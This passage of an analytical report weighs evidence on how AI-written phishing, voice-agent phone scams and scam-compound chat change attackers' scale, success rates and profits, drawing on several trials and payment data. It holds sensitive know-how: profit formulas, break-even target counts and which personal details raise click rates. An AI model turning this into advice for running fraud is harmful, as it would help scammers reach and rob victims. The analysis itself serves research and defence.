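Participants' explanations suggest that the AI emails worked because of their personal content. About 40% of respondents in the two AI groups said that personal content had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. Respondents found the language and layout of the AI and expert emails equally trustworthy.

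However, each group had about 25 people, so "on par with human experts" is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of AI to expert click rates is about 0.60 to 1.65, so the AI emails' click rate could have been 40% lower than the experts' or 65% higher. The ratio of AI to control click rates could be anywhere from 1.5 to 14, which would put quality's share of the increase between 13% and 50%.

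A formatting mistake adds to the doubt. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link ran on over the rest of the message instead of covering a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. The researchers note that the difference is not statistically significant, and it may well be noise. But the experts' 54% click rate, the benchmark for the whole comparison, depends partly on the misformatted emails.

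The human benchmark also changed between experiments. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-4's emails had a click rate of about 37%, against 74% for the human experts' emails. In the later experiment, both rates were 54%. AI caught up partly because its own click rate rose, but the fall in the human rate accounts for about half of the change. The two experiments used different emails and different people, so it is hard to judge the trend from click rates alone.

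A better sign of progress is how much editing the AI emails needed. Heiding and colleagues themselves judged that 25% of the AI emails from 2023 needed no changes, compared with 71% of those from 2024.

### What the production times measure

The estimate of 30 minutes for an expert email comes from a test in which two of the researchers separately looked up four people and wrote to each, which took about 34 minutes per person. In the experiment itself, everyone in the expert group received the same email. If that email had taken 30 minutes to write, that would be 1.25 minutes for each of the 24 recipients, hardly more than the AI's one minute.

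The 30-fold scale effect and the equal click rates therefore come from comparing the AI with two different human baselines. An expert who writes to each person individually is slow, but might get more clicks than the shared email did, just as the researcher at Braunschweig got more clicks than the AI. An expert who sends one well-chosen email to a group of similar people is almost as fast as the AI. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that such an email is unlikely to work on a larger and more varied group, so the AI would regain its advantage with that group, but the experiment didn't test this.

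The 15-minute figure for the control email has a similar problem, because spammers don't rewrite their message for every recipient. If a spammer spends 15 minutes on a template and sends it to 1,000 people, each email takes 0.9 seconds of writing. An AI that needs a minute per email would then be 67 times slower, and the scale effect would be strongly negative. But the AI needs no human labour during that minute, so the spammer could run many copies at once. Production times are a poor measure of scale when the alternative is bulk mail, because bulk spammers are limited by how many emails they can deliver and how many addresses they have.

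| Comparison | Attempts | Success rate | Clicks | Scale share | Quality share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik: AI against handwritten personal emails | × 9.3 | × 0.43 | × 4.0 | 161% | −61% |
| Czybik: AI personal against generic, same number sent | × 1 | × 1.8 | × 1.8 | 0% | 100% |
| Heiding: AI against control, published times | × 15 | × 4.7 | × 70 | 64% | 36% |
| Heiding: AI against experts, published times | × 30 | × 0.99 | × 30 | 100% | 0% |

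The two experiments gave different results on how AI compares with a skilled human. The ratio of AI to human click rates was 0.43 at Braunschweig (confidence interval about 0.30 to 0.62) and 0.99 among the volunteers (about 0.60 to 1.65). These intervals barely overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The volunteer experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than those at Braunschweig, and its human experts were weaker competition in one respect because they sent everyone the same text. The volunteers had also told the researchers their field and affiliation, which made it easier for the tool to find the right person. A strong model may well match an expert who writes to each target individually, but neither experiment tested that.

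### Topic and sender matter more than the author

A much larger trial isolates the effect of the writing. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 university employees. In lateral phishing, the attacker writes from a colleague's hijacked account, so all the emails appeared to come from inside the organisation. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote an email on each of three topics, following identical instructions. The researchers then made small edits to the human versions so that the sender, subject, urgency and personalisation matched. The emails that posed as a supervisor's used the name of each recipient's actual supervisor.

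| Email | Clicked: human-written | Clicked: GPT-4 | Entered data: human-written | Entered data: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer from an unknown colleague | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All emails | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Overall, GPT-4's emails got 1.11 times as many clicks per recipient, with a confidence interval of about 0.99 to 1.25. Nearly all of the difference came from the eclipse email. Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 is below 1.96, the usual threshold for a two-sided test. It is fair to say that GPT-4's emails did about as well as a professional's, and this conclusion is far more secure with thousands of recipients per author than the same conclusion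 drawn from 25.

Changing the scenario had a much larger effect than changing the author. The supervisor's request got 4.6 times as many clicks as the job offer. Of the people who had entered data, 34 completed a questionnaire. They gave the internal email address as a strong reason for their trust and rated it higher than urgency.

This also complicates the Braunschweig result, because the personal emails there contained details about the recipient but were also about more attractive topics than a password reset. Some of the 1.8-fold gain may have come from the topic, and a generic email about a well-chosen conference might have done nearly as well. The experiment didn't include such an email, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the topic.

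Click rates also vary greatly between organisations, as *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) found. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, tested generic AI-written emails in a trial with 36,699 participants. Czybik and colleagues summarise the results: click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and AI emails beat traditional ones in some cases. They also describe a master's thesis by Nathan Sniegowski, with 23,743 participants, in which AI-written emails often seemed more credible because they were relevant and polished.

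A 30% click rate at one company and a 4% rate at a university are weak evidence of which email was better. Comparing emails is informative only when similar people in the same organisation receive them, so the trials that randomly assigned recipients to groups deserve more weight than the higher click rates reported elsewhere.

### Which personal details help

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the US to judge simulated phishing emails. The participants first described their own jobs, and GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each person, using four levels of detail. The lowest level used only the name of the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the highest added a co-worker and a shared project. Participants knew the emails were fake and said what they would do if they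 received each one.

The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the lowest level to 43.0% at the highest, a ratio of 1.35. The two middle levels, at about 36%, were not clearly different from the lowest. Most of the gain came at the highest level, which added the co-worker and the project. At that level, GPT-4o mentioned the co-worker in 300 of 358 emails, and participants said they would open the link in 47% of those. The published percentages imply a figure of about 21% for the other 58. GPT-4o chose when to mention the co-worker, so other differences between the emails may explain part of this gap.

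Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. One participant, for example, noticed an email about lesson plans, which were not part of their job. Participants supplied the details in this study, and an attacker who had to guess them from the web would make more mistakes. Stated intentions are also a poor guide to actual clicks, because people who know they are judging phishing emails read them differently from people clearing an inbox. The comparison between levels is therefore more useful than the percentages.

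Among participants who said they would not open the link, the share who said they would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of personalisation to 28% at the highest, and the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. Fewer reports could let a campaign run longer before the organisation notices it, an advantage that click rates don't measure.

Two student theses give similar evidence from real emails. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026) found that AI-written personalized emails had a substantially higher click rate than one generic email at the Politecnico di Milano. Getting the recipient's name right was essential, and a relevant topic made a large difference. But the people who received personalized emails had volunteered through courses on cybersecurity and machine learning, while the IT department supplied the addresses for the generic email. As at Braunschweig,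 some of the gap may be due to differences between the recipients rather than the emails.

The other thesis, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions* (Utrecht University), reports a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm. Personalised AI-written emails got more clicks than generic emails had in past campaigns, and more people completed the requested action. This comparison is weak because staff and circumstances change between campaigns. Within the campaign, emails tailored to the organisation led to more completed actions than emails tailored to the individual, possibly because very personal messages make people suspicious. GPT-4o did no better than the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini.

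None of the trials used a model as capable as those of late 2026, so their AI click rates may well be too low for today. But if models of different strength already performed alike, as in this last result, the facts available about a person may limit the click rate more than the quality of the writing does. The Braunschweig trial is evidence that model strength does matter, since its small models handled long profiles badly. Better models would probably help most when there is a lot of information about the target.

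Researchers have studied text messages less. In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had 24 people rank personalised messages written by GPT-4 and by students, who had 15 minutes to write up to four. The participants often found the AI's messages more convincing, especially those about work. The researchers removed the weakest student messages before the test, but hurried students are still an easier baseline to beat than experts.

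### From a click to a loss

The trial by Bethany and colleagues covers part of what happens after a click, because its links led to a page that asked for login details. Of those who clicked, 44% entered data, whether a human or GPT-4 had written the email. In this trial, then, the difference in data entry was proportionally as small as the difference in clicks.

The supervisor's request had a larger advantage over the job offer in data entered than in clicks. It was 4.6 times as effective at getting clicks but more than ten times as effective at getting data, because about 50% of those who clicked on it entered data, compared with 23% for the job offer. Its extra clicks therefore did not come only from curious people who stopped at the password page. The Utrecht result on individual tailoring showed the opposite pattern, so experiments have to measure data entry as well as clicks to tell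 which pattern holds.

Entering a password doesn't always lead to a financial loss. Bethany and colleagues cite a study of real phishing campaigns by Oest and colleagues, in which at least 7.42% of visitors to phishing pages gave up their credentials and later suffered fraudulent transactions. This figure comes from actual crime and is near the top of the 0.6% to 7.9% range that Heiding and colleagues borrowed from marketing. But the campaigns took place before language models became common, so the study can't show whether AI changes the rate.

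Click rates also don't account for spam filtering. At Braunschweig, the university's spam filter let all the test emails through by arrangement. Heiding and colleagues dropped candidate control emails that filters had blocked. Both experiments therefore measure how people respond to emails that reach them. If filters stop half of all bulk spam and none of the personal emails, the true quality ratio is twice the measured one.

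The experiments also do not measure how much harm each successful attack causes. A click by a student assistant counts the same as a click by a payroll officer, although the payroll officer's account may be worth far more to a thief.

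## How do cheaper and better attempts change what attackers do?

Attackers decide how many attempts to make and whom to approach, and those who want money base these decisions partly on what an attempt earns. A change in attempts, success or harm therefore tends to change the others, even though a log split treats them as separate quantities.

For such an attacker, an attempt is worth making when

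$$
\text{payoff} \times \text{click rate} \times \text{conversion rate} > \text{cost per attempt}
$$

Suppose 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful attempt and each success brings in $136, the middle values that Heiding and colleagues use. Each click is then worth about $3.20. An email that costs one cent and takes no labour is profitable if more than 0.3% of recipients click. An email that takes half an hour to write costs about $1.14 at the world average wage of $2.25 an hour, so it needs a click rate of 36% to break even. At the US average of $34.55 an hour, it costs more than $17 and would lose money even if everyone clicked.

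AI can raise the left side of the inequality with better messages or lower the right side by saving labour. (A charge per message, an old proposal against spam, would raise the right side.)

### A model of the phisher's profit

Heiding and colleagues turn this rule into an hourly profit:

$$
\text{profit per hour} = \frac{m\,p\,q - C}{t} - w
$$

Here *m* is the payoff, *p* the click rate, *q* the conversion rate, *C* the non-labour cost of an email, *t* the hours an email takes, and *w* the hourly wage the phisher could earn elsewhere. A positive result means that phishing pays better than a job.

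The click rates and times come from their experiment with 101 volunteers. The payoff of $136 is an industry average over many kinds of phishing. Using AI to research the target and write the message adds four cents to the one-cent cost of an email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of the writing alone at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email.

| Wage and conversion rate | Control email | Human expert | AI alone | AI with human check |
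|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wage, 0.6% | −$34.2 | −$33.7 | −$11.2 | −$24.6 |
| US wage, 2.35% | −$33.1 | −$31.1 | $65.7 | $7.4 |
| US wage, 7.9% | −$29.6 | −$22.9 | $309.6 | $108.8 |
| World wage, 0.6% | −$1.9 | −$1.4 | $21.1 | $7.7 |
| World wage, 2.35% | −$0.8 | $1.2 | $98.0 | $39.7 |
| World wage, 7.9% | $2.7 | $9.4 | $341.9 | $141.1 |

AI alone is the most profitable method in every row. Phishing by hand earns more than a job only at the world wage, and only if the expert gets at least the middle conversion rate.

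These figures leave out the cost of building the tool. Heiding and colleagues estimate that it takes 260 hours, or $16,120 at a machine-learning engineer's wage of $62 an hour. A phisher at the world wage recovers that cost after 2,832 targets at the high conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle one and 45,860 at the low one. This estimate uses a US wage for the programmer but a world wage for the phisher. If the programmer earned $2.25 an hour, the work would cost $585 and the middle break-even point would fall to about 360 targets, though few people who can build such a tool earn so little.

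They also conclude that AI overtakes the human expert at around 5,000 targets, whatever the conversion rate. With their own inputs, that point is closer to 15,500, because AI saves only about $1.04 per target. But an expert would need almost four years of full-time work to write to 15,500 people, while the AI tool would need about 260 hours.

### Speed against quality

Having a person check the AI's emails raised the click rate from 53.8% to 56.0%, but at the world wage and the middle conversion rate, the checking cut hourly profit from $98 to about $40.

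The real drop is probably larger. With the published mean of 4.4 minutes per email, the formula gives about $21 an hour. The published $39.7 may be an average of each email's hourly profit, which would overweight the emails that took only a minute to check. The correction matters most at the US wage, where it turns a profit of $7 an hour into a loss of about $11.

For a phisher who is short of time, speed matters far more than quality here. Even if checking made every recipient click, hourly profit would be only about $41, because the phisher would send fewer than 14 emails an hour instead of 60. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on the gain of two percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of about 25.

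For a phisher with a limited list of targets, checking each email is worthwhile only if the conversion rate is high. At the middle rate, checking an email brings in about 7 cents of extra revenue and costs about 13 cents in labour, so it loses money. At the high rate, the extra revenue is 24 cents, so the phisher would do better to check every email. Heiding and colleagues make an exception for single, carefully chosen targets, such as John Podesta of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign.

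### Weak points in the model

Profit rises almost in proportion to the model's conversion rates, which are borrowed from marketing. The best check on them is *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which measured a fraud rate of at least 7.42% on real phishing sites, close to the model's high value. But it counted fraud only on accounts at one large financial company. People who click on a bulk email and have no account with the imitated company can't lose money that way, so the rate over all clicks may be lower.

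The model's payoff or conversion rate also seems too high for ordinary bulk phishing. In the model, a spammer who pays one cent per email and gets a 4% click rate, like that of the generic emails at Braunschweig, would make about $118,000 from every million emails delivered. Known earnings from spam are far smaller. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of online crime, cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. Much of that spam was advertising rather than phishing, so the comparison is rough.

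The model also leaves out the work that follows a click, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates their profit estimates. If each click takes ten minutes of human effort to turn into money or give up on, AI's hourly profit falls from $98 to about $13. Follow-up work also shrinks AI's advantage over the expert, because writing faster then saves a smaller share of the total time. Before subtracting the wage, AI earns 29 times as much per hour as the expert without follow-up work, but only about five times as much with it.

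Most of the work in stealing from bank accounts may come after the thief has the passwords. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice. A thief who collects ten times as many passwords but recruits no more mules will steal little more than before, so the conversion rate will fall by almost as much as the number of clicks rises.

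### More attackers

Better messages can increase the number of attempts by making phishing attractive to more people. At US wages and the middle conversion rate, an expert who phishes by hand earns $31 an hour less than in an ordinary job, while a phisher who uses AI earns $66 an hour more. Some people who would not otherwise phish for a living would presumably start.

The newcomers then compete for the same victims. Heiding and colleagues note that the large profits may last only until people adapt. If newcomers kept arriving until AI phishing paid no better than the world average wage, revenue per email would fall 95%, from $1.72 to about 9 cents, because recipients had grown warier or earlier attackers had already emptied their accounts. Measured success would then be far lower than before AI, even though each email was as well written as an expert's.

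Fear of arrest, lack of skill and the shortage of mules would probably stop the influx well before that point. Even so, a quality effect can later become a scale effect, and the added scale can then reduce the measured quality.

### Poorer and less promising targets

According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attackers who put effort into each target reach far fewer people than mass attackers do, so they must pick people of above-average value. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a pet's name, which may get an attacker into an occasional bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

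With AI, researching a million people and writing to each would cost $40,000, at four cents a person. In Heiding and colleagues' model, each successful attack must bring in at least $89 to break even if an expert paid the world wage does the work, and about $7 if the AI tool does it. At US wages, those minimums are about $1,360 and $50.

Two recent sources predict the same shift in other crimes. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports that its prototype uses about $0.70 of commercial model output per attack, and predicts that automation will make small victims worth extorting. The *Complex Systems* podcast episode "LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar" says that sophisticated cons have become cheap enough to run on ordinary people.

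New targets of this kind pull down the average harm. In an invented town, 1,000 people could each lose $500 to a phisher and another 9,000 could each lose $20. An expert who needs $89 writes only to the first 1,000, while the AI tool writes to all 10,000. If the success rate is the same for everyone, the number of attempts rises tenfold, but the average loss falls from $500 to $68 and total losses rise by only 36%. A forecast that multiplied attempts by ten and held the average loss fixed would be badly wrong. (The money also understates the harm if $20 matters more to the poorer victims.)

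Cheap attempts pull down the success rate too, because attackers start with the people most likely to fall for the fraud. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats the choice of targets as a sorting problem. Some people are "viable", meaning that an attack on them yields a net gain *G*, and an attack on anyone else loses its cost *C*. Attacking everyone pays only if the viable share of the population, *d*, is large enough:

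$$
d > \frac{C}{G + C}
$$

If 1% of people are viable targets, attacking everyone is profitable only if the gain from a viable target is more than 99 times the cost of a failed attack. Otherwise the attacker must guess who is viable from visible signs, such as occupation or neighbourhood, and attack only the people most likely to be viable.

In Herley's main example, an attacker shown one viable and one non-viable person at random picks out the viable one 90% of the time. With 1% of people viable and a gain of nine times the cost, the most profitable plan is to attack 1.63% of the population, and 21% of those attacks succeed. If the cost falls to a tenth, the same calculation gives a plan that covers about 17.5% of the population. Attempts rise elevenfold but victims only 2.4-fold, because the success rate drops to under 5%. The rate drops because the added targets are less likely to be viable,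 not because the messages are less convincing.

### Messages that set off alarms

More attempts also mean more chances for someone to notice. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model a phisher who wants to get into one organisation without being reported. The phisher needs at least one person to click and no person or filter to raise the alarm:

$$
P(\text{undetected entry}) = \left[1-(1-p)^{n}\right]\times(1-a)^{n}
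$$

Here *n* is the number of messages sent to the organisation, *p* is the chance that a recipient clicks, and *a* is the chance that a message triggers an alert from a person or a machine. As *n* increases, the first bracket grows and the second term shrinks, so the phisher's chance of success rises to a peak and then falls.

| Case | Click rate | Human reports | Machine detects | Best number of messages | Chance of undetected entry |
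|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes like a human spear phisher | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
| Detection improves as well | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

Without AI, sending 100 messages instead of 26 would reduce the phisher's chance of getting in undetected from 28% to about 8%. AI that only made messages cheaper would therefore barely help against a single organisation, but AI that makes them more convincing helps a lot, and leads the phisher to send fewer.

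Lohn and Jackson point out that a person can easily write nine good messages by hand, so automation adds little against one target. But it could write nine good messages to each of a great many organisations, including some that were previously too obscure to attract spear phishers. By their figures, 26 AI-written messages spread over three organisations would produce almost nine times as many undetected entries as 26 messages written without AI and sent to one organisation.

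The inputs are rough guesses, as Lohn and Jackson say, but the main result holds under some changes to them. If people report AI-written messages as often as ordinary ones, the best number of messages to send is eight, and the chance of entry is still 77%. The structural assumptions matter more. The model treats every message as independent and assumes that defenders who catch one can find all the others.

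Real defences are slower than that. Oest and colleagues found that phishing sites stayed undetected for an average of nine hours after the first victim's visit, and that 38% of victims' visits came after detection. Size didn't always expose a campaign either. The largest one they tracked ran for 259 days, and the top 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of victims. These were mass attacks on the public, where nobody sees all the messages, so Lohn and Jackson's model fits a single company with an alert security team better than it fits consumer fraud.

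### Why a bad message can be good business

A more convincing first message can lower a scammer's profit. The classic "Nigerian" scam offers the recipient a share of a fortune in return for fees paid in advance. Herley found that 51% of the scam emails in one online catalogue named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries, long after the story had become a joke.

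Herley argues that sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes work. The scammer wastes that work on people who reply, see through the scam after a week and pay nothing. An absurd story keeps most of them from replying and leaves the scammer with the most gullible.

In an invented example, a million plausible emails bring 1,000 replies, ten of which end in a payment of $2,000. A million absurd emails bring 50 replies, five of which end in a payment of the same size. If each correspondence costs $20 in labour, the plausible emails earn $20,000 and cost $20,000, leaving no profit, while the absurd ones earn $10,000 and cost $1,000, leaving $9,000.

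*Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2023) argues that this logic no longer holds because language models can carry on the correspondence. If AI cuts the cost of each correspondence to 50 cents, the plausible email makes $19,500 and the absurd one just under $10,000. The plausible email becomes more profitable once a correspondence costs less than about $10.50. Switching to it raises replies twentyfold but only doubles payments, so an experiment that counted replies would overstate the gain in success by a factor of ten.

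Herley's account is plausible but has little direct evidence. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that the account relies on how often crude scam emails appear, with no data on how often they work. The emails may come from inexperienced scammers who copy an old format and rarely succeed. If lack of skill is the explanation, crude emails should disappear once anyone can get a model to write a better one, whereas if they are a deliberate screen, they should persist until AI can also handle the replies.

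### Reading a log split as a cause

A log split correctly measures how much each quantity changed, but it doesn't show which of AI's abilities caused the change, because attackers' responses also affect the quantities. In each example below, AI directly changes only what the second column lists.

| Example | What AI changes | Attempts | Success per attempt | Harm per success | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
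| Town with poorer targets | Cost per attempt | × 10 | × 1 | × 0.14 | × 1.4 |
| Herley's sorting problem | Cost per attempt | × 11 | × 0.22 | × 1 | × 2.4 |
| Lohn and Jackson, one organisation | Clicks and reports per message | × 0.35 | × 8.5 | × 1 | × 2.9 |
| Advance-fee scam | Cost of follow-up | × 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 |

The split between scale and quality is most misleading for the advance-fee scam. It attributes the whole increase to quality, yet the scammer could have sent the plausible email all along, and it became worth sending only because the follow-up got cheaper. In Lohn and Jackson's model, the split attributes 198% of the increase to quality and −98% to scale, as if AI had limited the number of messages, when the phisher sent fewer because fewer were needed.

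Sometimes a person's attacks can't be divided into a share caused by AI's speed and a share caused by its quality. In Heiding and colleagues' model, at US wages and the middle conversion rate, phishing with the control email earns $33 an hour less than a job. With AI's speed but the control email's click rate, it earns $15 less, and with AI's click rate but the control email's speed, it earns $28 less. With both AI's speed and its click rate, it earns $66 more. Someone who takes up phishing for that money does so only because AI provides speed and quality together.

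Phishing experiments avoid much of this problem because the researcher fixes the recipients and the number of emails. Their click rates measure how a better message affects a given group of people. Loss statistics also reflect attackers choosing new targets and new attackers joining in, so a fall in average success or average loss is not evidence that AI-written messages are unconvincing.

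## What do scam trials, payment records and loss statistics show?

Unlike a single phishing email, many scams need a long conversation. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. As in the advance-fee scams that Herley studied, the work begins when someone replies, so staff time limits the number of victims. According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, this limit held for years because scam networks needed trained people who spoke the victim's language, but generative AI has now removed it. If so, AI would greatly increase the scale of these scams even if it were no more persuasive than a person.

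### Staff time in scam compounds

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking, for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). The operations work in three stages: making contact, building trust and taking the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. This work is mostly sending text messages and following scripts, which a language model could do.

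The other 13% manage the operation, launder the money, run the technology and handle the last stage, which syndicates leave to their most skilled people. This limits the scale effect. If AI took over all the conversations and the syndicate retrained the freed staff to do the remaining work, the same 300 people could handle at most about 7.7 times as many victims (1/0.13), because each victim would still require that 13% of the work. The gain would be smaller if few of the retrained staff were good enough for the last stage.

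All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish their messages, translate them and draft replies. Some operations were testing whether one worker could use AI to chat with several victims at once, but nobody reported an AI system that ran the whole trust-building stage. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

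Payment records also suggest that these scams still depend on people. Jacqueline Burns Koven, head of cyber threat intelligence at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, told the US Senate that payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the Chinese New Year holiday since about 2022 (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). Burns Koven cites the drop as evidence that the scammers are in East and Southeast Asia. It also means that income falls when staff take a week off, though this may be because the senior staff who handle the money are away.

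### Phone scams by an AI agent

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether a voice agent built on GPT-4o could carry out five kinds of phone scam. The researchers played the victim, ran each scam five times, and checked on the real websites whether it had worked, for example whether money had left a bank account.

| Scam | Successes | Length of call | AI cost | Human labour at world average wage |
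|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency transfer | 2 of 5 | 122 seconds | $0.12 | $0.08 |
| Gmail login theft | 3 of 5 | 112 seconds | $0.28 | $0.07 |
| Instagram login theft | 2 of 5 | 77 seconds | $0.19 | $0.05 |
| Bank transfer | 1 of 5 | 183 seconds | $2.51 | $0.11 |
| Gift card for a fake tax official | 1 of 5 | 86 seconds | $0.17 | $0.05 |

(Lengths and costs are averages for successful calls. The last column applies the wage of $2.25 an hour from Heiding and colleagues' profit model.)

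Nine of the 25 calls succeeded (36%). With so few calls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 55%. Fang and colleagues put the average cost at under $0.75 per successful scam, but this leaves out failed calls. If failed calls cost as much as successful ones, each success costs about $1.80 on average, and each successful bank transfer about $12.50.

These amounts are small compared with what a victim might lose, but in all five scams they are higher than the cost of a human caller paid the world average wage. The AI is cheaper than a caller paid the US average wage in four of the five. The table is consistent with the insiders' claim that AI cost more than trafficked labour. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as the price of using models falls.

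Fang and colleagues played a credulous victim who handed over the password and security code, so the 36% measures only how often the agent then completed the technical steps. The success rate per attempt would also depend on how often real victims cooperate. To match a human scammer who never fails at the technical steps, the agent would have to persuade 2.8 times as many people. This gap has probably narrowed since 2024. For many of the scams, most failures came from transcription errors, such as a misheard password, and the researchers regard their results as a lower bound for later systems. The study is good evidence that an agent can complete the technical steps, and of what that costs, but it did not test whether people would believe the agent.

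### A week of chatting with a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues tested persuasion directly. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people for a study of how relationships form online, but one of the two was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers texted each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. The volunteers then filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner.

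The 22 people who finished trusted the AI more. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in the overall trust score less than 1% of the time (*p* = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest in emotional trust and sense of connection. It also scored higher on reliability and trust in online settings, but those gaps could be due to chance.

The AI also got more people to do what it asked. Of the 22 volunteers, 46% (ten people) installed the AI's app and 18% (four) installed the person's. Taken at face value, the AI's success rate was 2.5 times the person's.

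This ratio is much less certain than the difference in trust. Since every volunteer received both requests, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people agreed to both. The *p*-value is about 0.03 if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, and about 0.18 if none of them did, in which case chance would be a reasonable explanation. The requests also used different pretexts and different apps. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which some volunteers may have had more use for. The phishing experiments had the same problem, since their emails differed in topic.

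The human baseline was also weak. The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training in the scammers' methods. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and are often under threat, so a syndicate's own staff would probably do better. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI beats an experienced scammer.

Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. Several described it as kind and attentive, and one called it "a very good listener". Part of its advantage seems to have come from its unlimited time for each person. Workers in scam compounds, who may be managing dozens of conversations, have even less time for each victim than the human partners in this trial had for each volunteer. Cheap AI labour may therefore raise the success rate of long conversations as well as their number.

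The trial covers only the middle of the scam. Volunteers had agreed to chat every day, whereas strangers who receive an unexpected message can ignore it. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, mainly through lack of time or interest, and a real scammer's targets would presumably lose interest more often. Like the phishing experiments, the trial does not measure the number of attempts.

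### Payments to scams that buy AI tools

Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, which lets Chainalysis follow money from victims to scammers and from scammers to their suppliers. Burns Koven compared scams that had visibly paid Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and language models, with scams that had not.

| Measure | Payments to AI sellers | No visible payments | Ratio |
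|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue per operation (average) | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Revenue per day (median) | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Transfers per day (average) | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |
| Money per transfer (calculated) | $138 | $133 | 1.04 |

The average amount per transfer (daily revenue divided by daily transfers) is almost the same for both groups. On a log scale, the difference in the number of transfers accounts for about 98% of the difference in daily revenue.

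It would be easy to read this as an almost pure scale effect. But a transfer is already a success, because someone has believed the story and paid. The number of transfers is itself a product:

$$
\text{transfers per day} = \text{people approached per day} \times \text{share who pay} \times \text{transfers per victim}
$$

A scam could receive nine times as many transfers because it approached nine times as many people, which is a scale effect. It could also approach the same number of people but persuade nine times as many of them, which is a quality effect, or get each victim to pay nine times as often, which increases the harm per success. Any mixture of these would look the same on the blockchain, which doesn't record people who were approached but paid nothing.

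Although the two amounts are nearly equal, the true payment sizes in the two groups could differ widely, because the calculation divides a median by an average. A few very large operations pull up an average but hardly affect a median. Suppose three scams take in $100, $500 and $9,000 a day, in one, two and nine transfers. The median revenue is $500 and the average number of transfers is four, so the same division gives $125, although the average payment is $800. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that Chainalysis itself put the average scam payment in 2025 at $2,764, about 20 times the calculated amounts.

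Larger gangs may also simply buy more AI. Burns Koven compares different operations, not the same ones before and after they bought AI. A gang with more money can afford more tools, and a gang that makes more payments is more likely to make one that Chainalysis recognises.

Other figures in the same testimony suggest that this kind of selection is strong. Scams that buy phishing kits (ready-made fake websites) are 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and scams that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times as effective. Website templates can't plausibly multiply one gang's income by 688, so most of that difference probably reflects the kind of gang that buys a kit. The differences associated with AI are far smaller.

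The comparison group includes scammers who use AI, which makes AI's effect look smaller than it is. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers pay for AI tools through ordinary channels, where Chainalysis can't see the purchase. Payments for ChatGPT, which all of the recent insiders used, would usually go through these channels. Selection makes AI's effect look larger than it is, and the data don't show which error is bigger.

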